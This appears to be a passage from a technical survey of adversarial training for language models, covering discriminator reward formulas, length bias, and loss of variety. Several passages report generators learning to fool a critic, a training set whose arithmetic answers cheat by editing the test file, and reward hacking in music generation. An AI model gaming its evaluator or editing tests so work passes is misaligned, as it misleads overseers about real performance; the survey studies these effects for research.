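Most discriminators score each text on its own. Even the pairwise loss of Chi and colleagues compares two separately computed scores. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead gives the discriminator a dataset answer and a generated answer together. Its method, RARO, uses one language model as both the generator and the discriminator (called the critic). The critic receives the question and both answers, writes out its reasoning, and either picks the answer it thinks is from the dataset or declares a tie.

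The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. The generator receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0 if the critic picks the other one. In a tie, each receives a fixed reward between 0 and 1.

The tie option addresses a problem that arises once the generator's answers are as good as the dataset's. A critic that has to choose between them can then only guess, so the generator's reward is 0 or 1 at random and its updates follow that noise. If the critic picks the likelier answer, its average reward equals its probability of being right. With a tie reward of 0.55, declaring a tie therefore gives the critic a higher average reward whenever that probability is below 55%. Two equally good answers can then get the same reward. The exact value made little difference in tests by Cai and colleagues. Tie rewards of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 for the critic led to validation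 accuracies of 41.1%, 42.0% and 40.7% on mathematics problems.

They also removed each part of the method in turn, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same kind of problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for generator and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives no written reasoning | 35.9% |
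| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

SFT alone reached 35.7%, so adversarial training without the replay buffer brought no improvement over it. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The drops from removing the replay buffer or the written reasoning are less likely to be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues found that, without the replay buffer, the generator cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic. A critic that trains only on the latest answers can lose the ability to recognise an old strategy, which then works again. The full method draws half of the critic's examples from a store of all past answers, so old strategies remain in the training data. When the critic judged one answer at a time, training became unstable, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the random guessing described above.

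The mathematics results provide little evidence about length in style imitation. The model's responses grew longer throughout training, and Cai and colleagues count this as a sign of healthy training because longer reasoning helps solve problems. The critic compares only the final answers, so the extra reasoning did not lengthen the text it judged.

Poetry is closer to style imitation. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the dataset's in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after SFT. But the generator's and critic's rewards oscillated during training, as did the score on validation prompts, although that score trended upward. The tie option and the replay buffer evidently did not stabilise training on poetry as they did on mathematics. Length can also remain a shortcut when two answers are judged together, because if dataset poems are usually longer than generated ones,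 a critic given both can pick the longer one.

### What refitting costs and fails to correct

The compute needed for refitting depends mainly on the size of the discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues need little, because a refit adjusts only a few dozen weights and every new answer would need the same ratings even if the discriminator were frozen. Chi and colleagues train a discriminator as large as the generator, and their run with a 14-billion-parameter generator took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. Damani and colleagues generate 1,024 stories per training step, and each story that reaches the discriminator needs a summary from another language model.

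Training with a learned critic can also be slower. On an arithmetic puzzle, Cai and colleagues' method needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers, because the critic has to learn to tell answers apart before it can provide a useful reward. No such program exists for style, so the reward has to be learned, and the delay comes with it. Refitting the critic also makes training less stable, because the reward changes as training goes on. Damani and colleagues write that they reduced this instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it.

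Refitting the discriminator does not guarantee that output lengths match the dataset. In the SFT-initialised run of Wiliński and colleagues, the length gap grew from about 31 tokens to 154 even though the discriminator was refitted for every batch. The discriminator's AUC rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, possibly because half the weight in each refit stayed on the initial data, in which the lengths nearly matched.

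The generator also moved away from the dataset on the eight features taken together. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of feature values, tripled from 0.0075 to 0.0236. It also rose in two other runs that started from SFT models, one with a different generator and one with a different dataset, but fell in all three runs that started from instruction-tuned models. Adversarial training after SFT therefore improved the win-rate while making the answers less like the dataset's by this measure. A higher win-rate is weak evidence of closer imitation, and an AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove it either.

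The five final generators of Chi and colleagues also wrote longer answers than GPT-5-Chat on all four test sets, despite the constant refitting and the selection for acceptable length. The excess ranged from 13% to 33% on the main test set and from 35% to 77% on Dolly, a set of instructions from outside the training data. After SFT alone, the same models stayed within 9% of GPT-5-Chat's length on both sets. Chi and colleagues suggest that discriminator training preserves the starting model's length tendencies because the generator learns from its own answers.

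Finally, refitting may not bring back something that the generator has stopped producing. In the arithmetic task of Damani and colleagues, 10% of the dataset's answers cheat by editing the test file. The generator began to cheat around step 30, but the rate soon fell, probably because the refitted discriminator had learned to recognise cheating, and it ended at about 1%. Cheating was then much rarer in the generator's output than in the dataset, so an ideal discriminator would give cheating answers a score of around 0.9 and honest ones about 0.5. The updates should then have made cheating more common again, but a generator that almost never cheats produces very few cheating answers for them to reward. Losing the cheating answers is welcome, but a tenth of a story collection could disappear from the generator's output in the same way.

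## How the form and timing of the reward decide when the model stops

Some training methods give the generator a reward for every token and sum these rewards over the text. The formula that turns the discriminator's score into a reward can then shorten or lengthen texts by itself, even when the discriminator can no longer tell them from the dataset's texts.

Suppose the generator already matches the dataset, so an ideal discriminator gives every token a score of D = 0.5. If the reward per token is log D, each token adds −0.69 to the total. A 20-token text then gets −13.9 and a 100-token text gets −69.3, so the updates favour stopping early. If the reward is −log(1 − D), each token adds +0.69, and the updates favour continuing. If the reward is the logit, log D − log(1 − D), each token adds zero, so length doesn't affect the total.

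| Reward per token | Sum for 20 tokens | Sum for 100 tokens | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −13.9 | −69.3 | Stopping early |
| −log(1 − D) | 13.9 | 69.3 | Going on |
| D | 10 | 50 | Going on |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 2D − 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Subtracting the batch mean does not remove this bias. If half the texts in a batch have 20 tokens each and the other half have 100, the mean total reward under log D is −41.6. The short texts are then 27.7 above the mean and the long ones 27.7 below it.

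Refitting the discriminator only partly helps. Suppose that half of the dataset's texts have 20 tokens and half have 100, that the generator's wording is perfect, and that the discriminator scores each partial text by how common it is in the two sources. With log D as the reward, the generator begins to stop early more often. Long texts then become rarer in its output than in the dataset, so their tokens after the 20th score above 0.5 and are penalized less. The two lengths receive the same reward only when about 0.7% of the generator's texts are long. With −log(1 − D), the generator drifts toward long texts instead, and short texts practically disappear, with a share far below one in a trillion. With the logit, the rewards balance at the dataset's even split.

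### The same bias in imitation learning

The argument comes from research on control tasks, in which an agent takes a series of actions until an episode ends. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that most methods implicitly assign zero reward to all the time after the episode ends. An agent can therefore increase its total reward by ending the episode early if the reward at each step is negative, or by prolonging it if the reward is positive.

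They illustrate the bonus case with a task that has two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and on to the goal. Another agent steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. Under the reward −log(1 − D), the backward step earns nothing because the expert never takes it, but the agent collects the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 twice. With natural logarithms and a discount of 1% per step, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's route 1.78. Refitting the discriminator would not help, because it is already an ideal one fitted to the detouring agent.

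The reward formula can produce part of the expert's performance without any information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant score of 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step. It still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because the task rewards survival. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

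*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports how episode length varied with the sign of the reward. With rewards that were always positive, every episode ran to the time limit and the agent never learned the task. Rewards that were always negative worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could also end in failure, they led to shorter episodes and fewer successes. Neutral rewards, which can be positive or negative, gave slightly longer episodes because the agent finished the task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) identifies the logit as a neutral reward and warns that heavy penalties can push an agent to end the episode as quickly as possible. Text generation resembles the tasks with several ways to end, since the generator can write the end-of-text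 token after any word, whether or not the text is complete.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) tested several reward formulas on simulated robots and simplified Atari games in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and their results fit the same pattern. On the robot tasks, where episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, the logit did slightly better than −log(1 − D). In the games, where episodes could end early, both the logit and log D did poorly. Chirra and colleagues think the likely reason is that these rewards were mostly negative and encouraged agents to end the game. The two sets of tasks differ in many other ways, so this is not a clean test of the explanation.

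An automated search for a better formula found one that gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and 0.25 when D = 0.5. It beat the older formulas in the games. But if the rewards were summed over tokens with D at 0.5 throughout, a 20-token text would receive 5 and a 100-token text 25. A formula that works well where survival is desirable could therefore make a language model ramble.

The logit is neutral when the match is perfect, but Kostrikov and colleagues explain that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so the logit is mostly negative and the agent learns to finish early. In text, this is the same advantage for short outputs described in the section on length, because the logits add up to the log-ratio r(y) when the discriminator scores each token given the text before it. The logit removes the bias caused by the reward formula, but not the bias caused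 by accumulating evidence.

None of these experiments trained a language model. Applying their results to text is an inference that treats each token as a step and the end-of-text token as the action that ends the episode. The same arithmetic applies to any training method that sums rewards over tokens, but how much shorter or longer a real generator's outputs would become depends on other choices, especially the discount.

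### Paying for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by also having the discriminator score the time after an episode ends. The agent then enters an extra "absorbing" state and stays there. An indicator marks this state, and all its other features are zero. Both the expert's and the agent's recorded episodes include it, so the discriminator learns how typical this state is of the expert. The return for the last step becomes its own reward plus the discounted rewards for all the time in the absorbing state. This sum has a simple closed form, but using it directly made training much less stable. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks that the uncorrected version had failed to learn.

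The equivalent for text would be to pad every finished text to a common length and score the padding tokens too. With a limit of 100 tokens and D = 0.5 at every token, a 20-token text and a 100-token text would both have a total reward of −69.3 under log D.

If the generator's texts differed in length from the dataset's, the score for padding would change. Suppose all dataset texts have 60 tokens and all generator texts have 20, so that padding fills 40% of the positions in the dataset and 80% in the generator's output. An ideal discriminator that does not know the position gives padding a score of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33 and well-chosen ordinary tokens a score of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. With log D as the reward, a position earns −1.10 for padding and −0.29 for an ordinary token, so the updates now favour longer texts, as they should.

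### Scoring the text before it is finished

Researchers working on text GANs wanted rewards for parts of a text because a single score at the end does not show which words were at fault. Some of their methods add up these rewards and others do not, and the sign of the reward formula matters only in those that do.

In SeqGAN, Yu and colleagues value each token by the average score of several completions, called rollouts, of the text up to and including that token. If completions average 0.4 after the seventh token and 0.1 after the eighth, the eighth is probably a bad choice, even if the rest of the sampled text is fine. Each value estimates the same final score, so a longer text doesn't get a larger total and the summing bias doesn't arise.

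Rollouts take a lot of computation. With eight completions per token, a 500-token text would require generating about a million extra tokens. Yu and colleagues worked with much shorter texts, such as Chinese poems of 20 characters. Experts on Chinese poetry judged SeqGAN's poems to be human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for poems from next-token training and 60% for real ones. Stability depended on the training schedule. When the generator trained for many steps between discriminator updates, it improved fast at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Updating the discriminator after every round of generator training kept the process stable.

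Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, argue that one final score carries too little information for texts of more than about 20 words. At every step, their system, LeakGAN, gives the generator the discriminator's internal features of the partial text, which are normally hidden from it. One part of the generator, the manager, turns these features into a goal, a direction in which they should move, and another part, the worker, chooses the next word. The worker's reward is the average cosine similarity between the manager's recent goals and the change in the features since each goal was set. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the text is moving in the intended direction. Each word gets its own reward without a sum over later words, so continuing the text does not by itself raise any word's reward. The manager still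 learns from the discriminator's final score, which LeakGAN estimates for partial texts much as SeqGAN does.

LeakGAN also replaces raw scores with ranks. In a batch of 64, the best text gets a reward of 0.997, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0.002, even if the discriminator scored all of them close to zero. This keeps the generator learning when the discriminator is much stronger than it is. Ranking could also amplify a length bias, although Guo and colleagues don't discuss this. If short texts score 0.012 and long ones 0.010, ranking puts every short text above every long one.

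Chen and colleagues score the opening of a text separately from the whole. In the full version of their idea, the discriminator scores every partial text directly, which makes rollouts unnecessary. They found it hard to coordinate so many scores because openings of different lengths are learned at different speeds. They therefore tested a version with two scores, one for the text cut at the dataset's average length and one for the complete text. Tokens before the cut get their value from completions up to the cut, and later tokens from completions up to the end, so text after the cut doesn't affect the value of tokens before it.

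The table shows their results on image captions and news sentences. BLEU-4 measures how many of the generator's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in human texts. The loss is the generator's average negative log-probability for human texts, so a generator that misses part of the dataset's variety has a higher loss.

| Training | BLEU-4, captions | Loss, captions | BLEU-4, news | Loss, news |
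|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 0.305 | 0.718 | 0.240 | 2.382 |
| SeqGAN | 0.294 | 1.082 | 0.261 | 2.773 |
| SeqGAN with scored openings | 0.345 | 0.836 | 0.263 | 2.547 |
| LeakGAN | 0.355 | 0.679 | 0.437 | 2.356 |
| LeakGAN with scored openings | 0.495 | 0.584 | 0.486 | 2.344 |

SeqGAN covered human texts less well than next-token training, and scoring the openings closed roughly two thirds of the gap on captions and more than half on news. LeakGAN did better than next-token training on both measures. But Chen and colleagues took the figures for the unmodified systems from earlier papers, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gains. The loss is also a poor measure of what a generator writes on its own. Lu and colleagues found in their own experiments that LeakGAN was more robust on long texts but introduced other kinds of mode collapse.

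BLEU is an even weaker guide than the loss, and neither shows whether a system stops at the right point. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) reports a simple model that chooses each word based on the previous four. It scored 20.67 on a five-word version of BLEU, almost the same as the training data's 20.73, although its sentences were very poor.

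LeakGAN wrote texts of fixed length in the artificial task from the section on length, so its results there show only how well it writes long sequences. Its sequences scored 1.3 worse than the source model's at 20 tokens and 3.1 worse at 40. The gap was about half of SeqGAN's at both lengths, but it more than doubled from 20 to 40 tokens.

### ScratchGAN's rewards for every token

ScratchGAN, trained by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, is the closest match to the summed rewards described at the start of this section. Its discriminator reads a sentence token by token and gives each partial sentence a score, D. The reward for a token is 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1 and equals zero at D = 0.5. The generator maximises the discounted sum of the current and later rewards. The researchers chose this scheme because they wanted to train without any SFT, and an untrained generator would have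 learned nothing from a single final score.

The discount greatly limits any bias from summing the rewards for each token. The best setting for news sentences multiplied a reward by 0.23 for each token of delay, so a constant reward of c per token adds up to at most 1.3c, however long the sentence gets. For Wikipedia sentences, the best multiplier was 0.79, which gives a limit of 4.8c. Without a discount, 80 extra tokens would add 80c. But the discount also gives a token almost no credit for consequences more than a few words later, including whether the sentence ends sensibly.

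In early experiments, ScratchGAN's generator produced too few short and long sentences, so its output lengths clustered in the middle of the dataset's range. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had expected the discriminator to detect this, since it reads the tokens in order and could in principle count them. When they added an explicit signal for each token's position to the discriminator's input, the lengths matched the dataset's much better, although the generator still seemed slightly biased towards short sentences. This is direct evidence that a discriminator can fail to use length even when it reads the full text, and that a small change to its input can largely correct the problem.

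Generated tokens usually score below 0.5, so their rewards are mostly negative, which could explain the remaining tendency towards short sentences. But ScratchGAN also pads finished sentences with spaces up to a fixed length, and its formula sums rewards over all positions up to that length. If the padding also earned rewards, it would have acted somewhat like Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state, and the tendency would need another explanation.

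None of ScratchGAN's 50 training runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed. Rewards for every token do not fully explain ScratchGAN's success, since an earlier system that also used them, but lacked ScratchGAN's other changes, did much worse when trained without SFT. It scored 0.084 on a measure of the distance between generated and human sentences, compared with 0.015 for ScratchGAN. The largest single improvement came from bigger batches, which average out the noise in the policy gradient. Variety remained a weakness by some measures. ScratchGAN's perplexity on human news sentences was 154, compared with 42 for next-token training, which optimises this measure directly.

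### One reward for the finished text

The recent methods of Chi, Wiliński, Damani, Cai and their colleagues all give one reward for the finished text. At D = 0.5, a text receives log 0.5 = −0.69 whether it has 20 tokens or 100, so the sign of the formula no longer affects length. This simple change completely removes the bias caused by summing log D over tokens.

A reward given only at the end of the text avoids directly favouring a particular length only if training doesn't discount it. If training multiplies the final reward by 0.99 for each token before it, a reward of D = 0.5 is worth 0.41 after 20 tokens and 0.18 after 100, which favours stopping early. If the reward is log D, which is negative, the discount favours stopping later because each extra token shrinks the penalty.

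A single reward also doesn't remove any bias in the score itself. The summing bias therefore cannot explain the long answers in Chi and colleagues' frozen run or the fluctuating length of Damani and colleagues' stories.

In theory, the choice of formula could also remove the advantage that short texts get from containing less evidence. Lu and colleagues describe a system called MaliGAN that uses D/(1 − D) as the reward, which for an ideal discriminator equals ρ(y)/π(y). Putting this into the policy gradient gives

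E[ (ρ(y)/π(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ] over generator texts = E[ ∇ log π(y) ] over dataset texts

The right-hand side is the gradient of SFT, as de Masson d'Autume and colleagues note. The generator's texts of length L have an average reward of ρ(L)/π(L). This is 1 at every length if the generator produces each length as often as the dataset does. Short texts then have no advantage on average, even if the generator's wording is imperfect.

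But this average depends on very rare texts. In the earlier example of a 200-token text with an average log-ratio of −4, a typical text gets a reward of e^−4 ≈ 0.02. If the log-ratios follow a normal distribution, half of the average reward of 1 comes from about one text in 430. A typical 25-token text gets 0.61. In most batches, short texts would therefore still get higher rewards, and the generator might shift far toward them before a rare, high-reward long text corrected it. MaliGAN reduces the noise by rescaling rewards with their running mean and variance. Lu and colleagues report that it improved variety somewhat in their experiments.

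The main drawback of a single reward is that it gives a weak signal about individual tokens, because they all share one multiplier. The generator can learn that a stock phrase lowered the score only over many samples, as the other words also appear in stories that score well and the rewards and penalties they receive cancel out. Suppose the phrase lowers the score by 0.1, while scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 for other reasons. If half of the stories contain the phrase, it takes about 64 stories before the difference reaches two standard errors. A phrase with half the effect takes four times as many.

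A single reward for the whole story also raises or lowers the probability of the end-of-text token along with those of the other tokens. Over many stories, these accidental changes cancel out if length and score are unrelated, but add up in one direction if the two are even slightly related. The single reward therefore passes on any length preference the discriminator has, but doesn't create one itself.

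### Dividing the update by the length

Length can also affect the model's update after the reward has been computed. Chi and colleagues compare several texts for the same prompt, which is the central idea of Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). The original version of GRPO also divides each text's update by that text's token count. Liu and colleagues criticised this division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

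If two answers to the same prompt, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, score equally far below the group's mean, both might have a multiplier of −1. Dividing it by the answer's length gives each token of the short answer −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.0025. Training therefore discourages the long answer's tokens only a quarter as strongly, although the answer scored just as badly. If both answers score equally far above the mean, the short one's tokens get +0.01 and the long one's +0.0025, so training encourages the short answer's tokens more strongly.

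The division therefore favours short texts among the good ones and long texts among the bad ones. If a group contains one good and one bad text of each length, the effects on average length cancel at first, but the bad texts still become longer on average than the good ones. Plotting length separately for high-scoring and low-scoring texts is useful because the overall mean could miss this difference.

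The policy gradient formula does not divide by length, so every token of both bad answers would get −1. Dividing all updates by the same constant, such as the maximum length, still weights the tokens equally and limits the size of the updates. Cai and colleagues left out the division by length in RARO. With a discriminator as the reward, leaving it out removes one possible source of drift, but any length bias in the discriminator's scores remains.

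## Why training against the score can make outputs repeat

Training makes texts with above-average scores more common. The generator's output stays varied only if a text's score falls as the text becomes more common. An ideal, constantly refitted discriminator lowers the score immediately, and a frozen one never does. Real discriminators usually lower it after a delay, which can be long enough for the generator to settle on a few outputs.

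### The best response to a fixed score

When the discriminator is constantly refitted and its logit is the reward, training reduces KL(π ‖ ρ). The optimum is therefore the dataset distribution, which has no more repetition than the dataset. Using D as the reward gives the same optimum. Damani and colleagues show that this reward corresponds to a different measure of distance between the distributions, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. The average reward is then 0.5 at a perfect match and lower otherwise.

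If the score is fixed, there is no penalty, and one text scores highest, the generator maximizes its average score by writing that text every time, because any other text would lower the average. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls this distribution collapse. If several texts tie for the highest score, the generator can divide its output among them, but at the optimum it never writes any others.

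Korbak stresses that even if training sampled all possible texts evenly and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the generator would still do best by writing only the highest-scoring text, because the objective doesn't reward variety. Researchers have reported less fluent and less varied output after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation. Korbak acknowledges that a single best output may be all that anyone wants from a translation, but style imitation requires variety because the differences between a dataset's texts are part of what the generator should learn.

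When the generator writes in response to prompts, it maximizes the score by producing a single text for each prompt, so outputs can still differ between prompts. If the discriminator doesn't receive the prompt, the same text scores highest for every prompt.

### An example with three phrases

Suppose that every text opens with phrase A, B or C, and that the discriminator considers only the opening.

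| Phrase | Share in dataset | Share in generator's texts | Ratio ρ/π | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.67 |

The generator is already close to the dataset and only needs to use C somewhat more and A somewhat less. But a generator that maximises these scores will write only C, the rarest phrase. A refitted discriminator then gives C a score of 0.17, the lowest of the three, and A and B scores close to 1, so the generator now maximises its score by no longer writing C.

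Whether training settles or oscillates depends on how far the generator moves between refits. An idealised update with the logit as the reward multiplies each phrase's share by its ratio ρ/π, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The table shows the shares of A, B and C after one and two rounds. Each round is a refit followed by the given number of updates.

| Updates per refit | After one round | After two rounds |
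|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 2 | 37%, 27%, 36% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 5 | 6%, 8%, 86% | 97%, 3%, 0.00003% |

With one generator update per discriminator refit, the generator reaches the dataset's shares and stays there. With two, it overshoots, returns to where it started, and keeps alternating between the same two sets of shares. With five, each swing is larger than the last. Smaller updates help only if the discriminator isn't refit proportionally less often, because twenty updates at a tenth of the size have the same effect as two full ones.

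*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes an even simpler cycle. One player changes x to make the product xy smaller, while the other changes y to make it larger. With gradient descent, the two players circle the balance point at x = y = 0 instead of reaching it. Something similar can happen with language models. When Cai and colleagues trained a generator without a replay buffer, it kept returning to the same strategies for fooling the critic.

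In a cycle, each version of the generator is repetitive, even if the outputs of all versions together resemble the dataset. Checkpoints saved at different points in training may repeat different phrases, so comparing them can help distinguish cycling from a generator that has permanently settled on one output.

Variety can also shrink in the ideal game if the generator can't match the dataset. Suppose it can learn only one of the three phrases. KL(π ‖ ρ) is then 0.69 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.61 for C, so the generator does best with A, the most common phrase in the dataset. Favouring a region with many dataset texts and leaving others out is called mode-seeking behaviour. It explains why the student in Chi and colleagues' toy experiment concentrated on one region. The frozen discriminator in the example instead favours C, because the generator underused C when the discriminator was trained.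 A surviving phrase that is rare in the dataset therefore suggests an outdated score, while a common one is also consistent with a generator of limited ability.

### Why a lost phrase may never return

After two rounds of five updates, C has almost disappeared, and a refitted discriminator would give it a score close to 1. In the idealised arithmetic, the next round brings C back, because each of the five updates multiplies its tiny share by a very large ratio. But real training estimates its updates from texts the generator writes, and C would rarely appear among them.

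A language model computes a preference for each option and converts these preferences into probabilities. On average, the policy gradient changes the preference for a phrase in proportion to

π(phrase) · ( reward for the phrase − average reward )

The first factor makes the push very weak for a phrase that the generator almost never writes, however high its score. With D as the reward, the push towards C is about 0.0000002. In SFT, the push is ρ(phrase) − π(phrase), which is 0.2 for C, about a million times stronger. SFT takes its examples from the dataset, so C keeps appearing in training even if the generator has stopped writing it.

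That tiny average push is also intermittent. At 1,024 texts per step, the number in Damani and colleagues' story experiment, C would appear in about one step out of 3,000. In the other steps, the discriminator has no text with C to score. When the probability of A and B falls, other phrases gain probability, but C gains almost none, because the policy gradient changes the preference for an unsampled phrase only in proportion to its current probability.

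The generator learns nothing from a comparison group in which all the texts are the same. If it answers a prompt eight times with identical text, each score equals the group's mean, so every multiplier is zero, even if the discriminator gives all eight answers a very low score.

### Repetition across texts

A discriminator that scores one text at a time can't directly detect that two outputs are alike. Each copy of a repeated story gets the same score it would get alone. Salimans and colleagues explain that, with images, the discriminator's gradients don't push the outputs to differ, so the outputs all move towards whatever the discriminator currently scores as most realistic. Once the outputs are identical, the discriminator learns to reject that image, but its gradients then push all the outputs in the same direction, so they never separate.

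A discriminator retrained on many generator texts can detect repetition indirectly by learning which phrases are too frequent in them. Damani and colleagues rely on this effect, arguing that a discriminator can exploit any feature that occurs "suspiciously often".

*Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence that classifiers can easily recognise text from the least varied generators, even when they judge each text separately. The researchers had 12 generators write product reviews and trained seven classifiers to distinguish these from reviews posted on Amazon. They also recruited 900 people, who each judged 20 reviews. The least varied generators fooled people most often.

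People had seen few examples from any one generator, while the classifiers had trained on 22,750 reviews from nearly every generator. A discriminator refitted on the latest batch has far less data to learn from about what has become too common. The 12 generators also differed in more than variety, and Gârbacea and colleagues didn't train any of them against these classifiers. Their results show that scoring texts separately doesn't rule out detecting repetition across them, but they don't show how quickly a discriminator would detect it during training.

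Some losses of variety are harder for a discriminator to detect from separate texts than an overused stock phrase is. If a generator writes only 10,000 different plots and the dataset contains a million, each plot may appear only once in a training batch. An ideal discriminator would identify which plots are too common, but a real one would have almost no evidence about any particular plot.

### Scoring several texts together

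Salimans and colleagues proposed minibatch discrimination as a remedy, which lets the discriminator compare the texts or images in a batch. The method computes features of each example, measures how close they are to the other examples' features, and adds this information to the discriminator's input. The discriminator still scores each example separately, but it can give an example a lower score for having many near-copies in the batch. Dataset examples and generated examples are in separate batches, so the discriminator can learn how much similarity is normal in the dataset.

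*PacGAN* (2017) proposes a simpler version, in which the discriminator receives several examples from the same source and gives the whole pack one score. If the generator in the three-phrase example writes only A, an ideal discriminator gives a single A a score of 0.33. Two independent dataset texts both open with A only 25% of the time, so a pair of As scores 0.2, and a pack of four scores 0.06. Larger packs therefore make the lack of variety easier to detect. Packing adds little computation because only the discriminator's first layer needs more parameters.

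Salimans and colleagues tested minibatch discrimination on images, where it made the samples more realistic. People distinguished generated handwritten digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. This result is weak evidence about variety. In language models, giving a whole pack one reward makes the signal for each text noisier, because the reward also depends on the other texts. Comparing several answers to the same prompt also requires several dataset answers to that prompt, which many datasets don't have. Packs can mix prompts instead, but differences between the prompts can then hide that the generator always answers each prompt the same way.

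Scoring texts together also can't by itself bring back a phrase the generator has stopped writing. A batch with one C among many As may score much better than a batch of only As, but the generator has to write a C before the score can reward it.

### Repetition within a text

Repetition within a single text is easier to detect than repetition across texts, because the discriminator sees all of it at once. If the dataset's texts rarely repeat themselves, a good discriminator gives a repetitive text a low score, but a weak or outdated one may reward it. Suppose that film reviews in the dataset use the word "funny" more often than the generator's reviews do, and that a simple discriminator adds 0.4 to the logit for each use. While the discriminator is frozen, a review with ten uses gets a logit 3.6 higher than an otherwise identical review with one, even if no dataset review uses the word more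 than three times. As with length, the score keeps rising after the generator's output has passed the range found in the dataset.

*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) gives examples of such failures in an early text GAN. The generator filled in missing words in film reviews and news text, and received log D as the reward for each word. With badly chosen training settings, it wrote one review that began "It is a very funny film that is very funny" and continued in the same way. The sentence is grammatical, but hardly any reviewer would write it, and Fedus and colleagues note that a discriminator may well recognise such text as unusual. In some of the failed runs, however, the generator moved from one common pattern to another, much as in the three-phrase example.

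Fedus and colleagues also found a case in which the discriminator couldn't locate an obvious repetition. The discriminator estimated the probability that each word was real rather than written by the generator. In a sentence containing "director director", replacing either word could make the sentence normal, so the discriminator gave both the same probability. The generator therefore wasn't properly penalised for the repeated word. The researchers solved this by also giving the discriminator the original text with its gaps, which identified the real words.

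In another failed run, the generator became much worse at predicting human text even though the measure being tracked improved greatly. That measure was based on the four-word sequences that generated reviews shared with human ones. The sample reviews all opened with "It" and a verdict on the film.

Even the successful version of MaskGAN lost some variety. Of its four-word sequences, 88.2% were unique, compared with 92.6% for the same architecture after next-token training alone and 91.9% for an ordinary language model. No two complete texts were the same. When raters compared individual film reviews, they preferred MaskGAN's 44.3% of the time and those from next-token training 18.3% of the time. Readers who see one text from each system can't easily notice that one system is less varied. The models were small and wrote texts of 20 to 40 words, so the failures are better evidence of the mechanism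 than of how often a current model would fail.

### A discriminator that prevented collapse in music

The strongest evidence that discriminators aren't mainly a cause of repetition comes from live music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a melody with chords, choosing each chord without knowing which notes come next. Supervised training produced varied chords that often didn't fit the melody. Reinforcement learning with a reward for fitting the melody improved the fit, but the model began to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that an earlier system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

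Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator that distinguished the model's chord sequences from those in the dataset. The model's reward was the sum of a score for fitting the melody, several rule-based penalties, and −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. The table shows results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of sequences contains.

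| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Human-composed chords in the dataset | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator recovered most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The reinforcement learning runs with and without it were otherwise identical, including their KL penalty and entropy bonus. Across three random seeds, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it. The effect was larger with a version of GRPO, where the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. In sessions, 12 experienced musicians also rated the new model higher than the earlier system for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had.

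The discriminator judged one chord sequence at a time, so this is further evidence that scoring outputs separately can improve variety across them. When the discriminator also received the melody, diversity fell to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra input made it easier for the discriminator to memorise training examples. In Damani and colleagues' work on stories, adding a discriminator to the judge's verdict also helped preserve variety, keeping the mix of styles closer to that of human stories.

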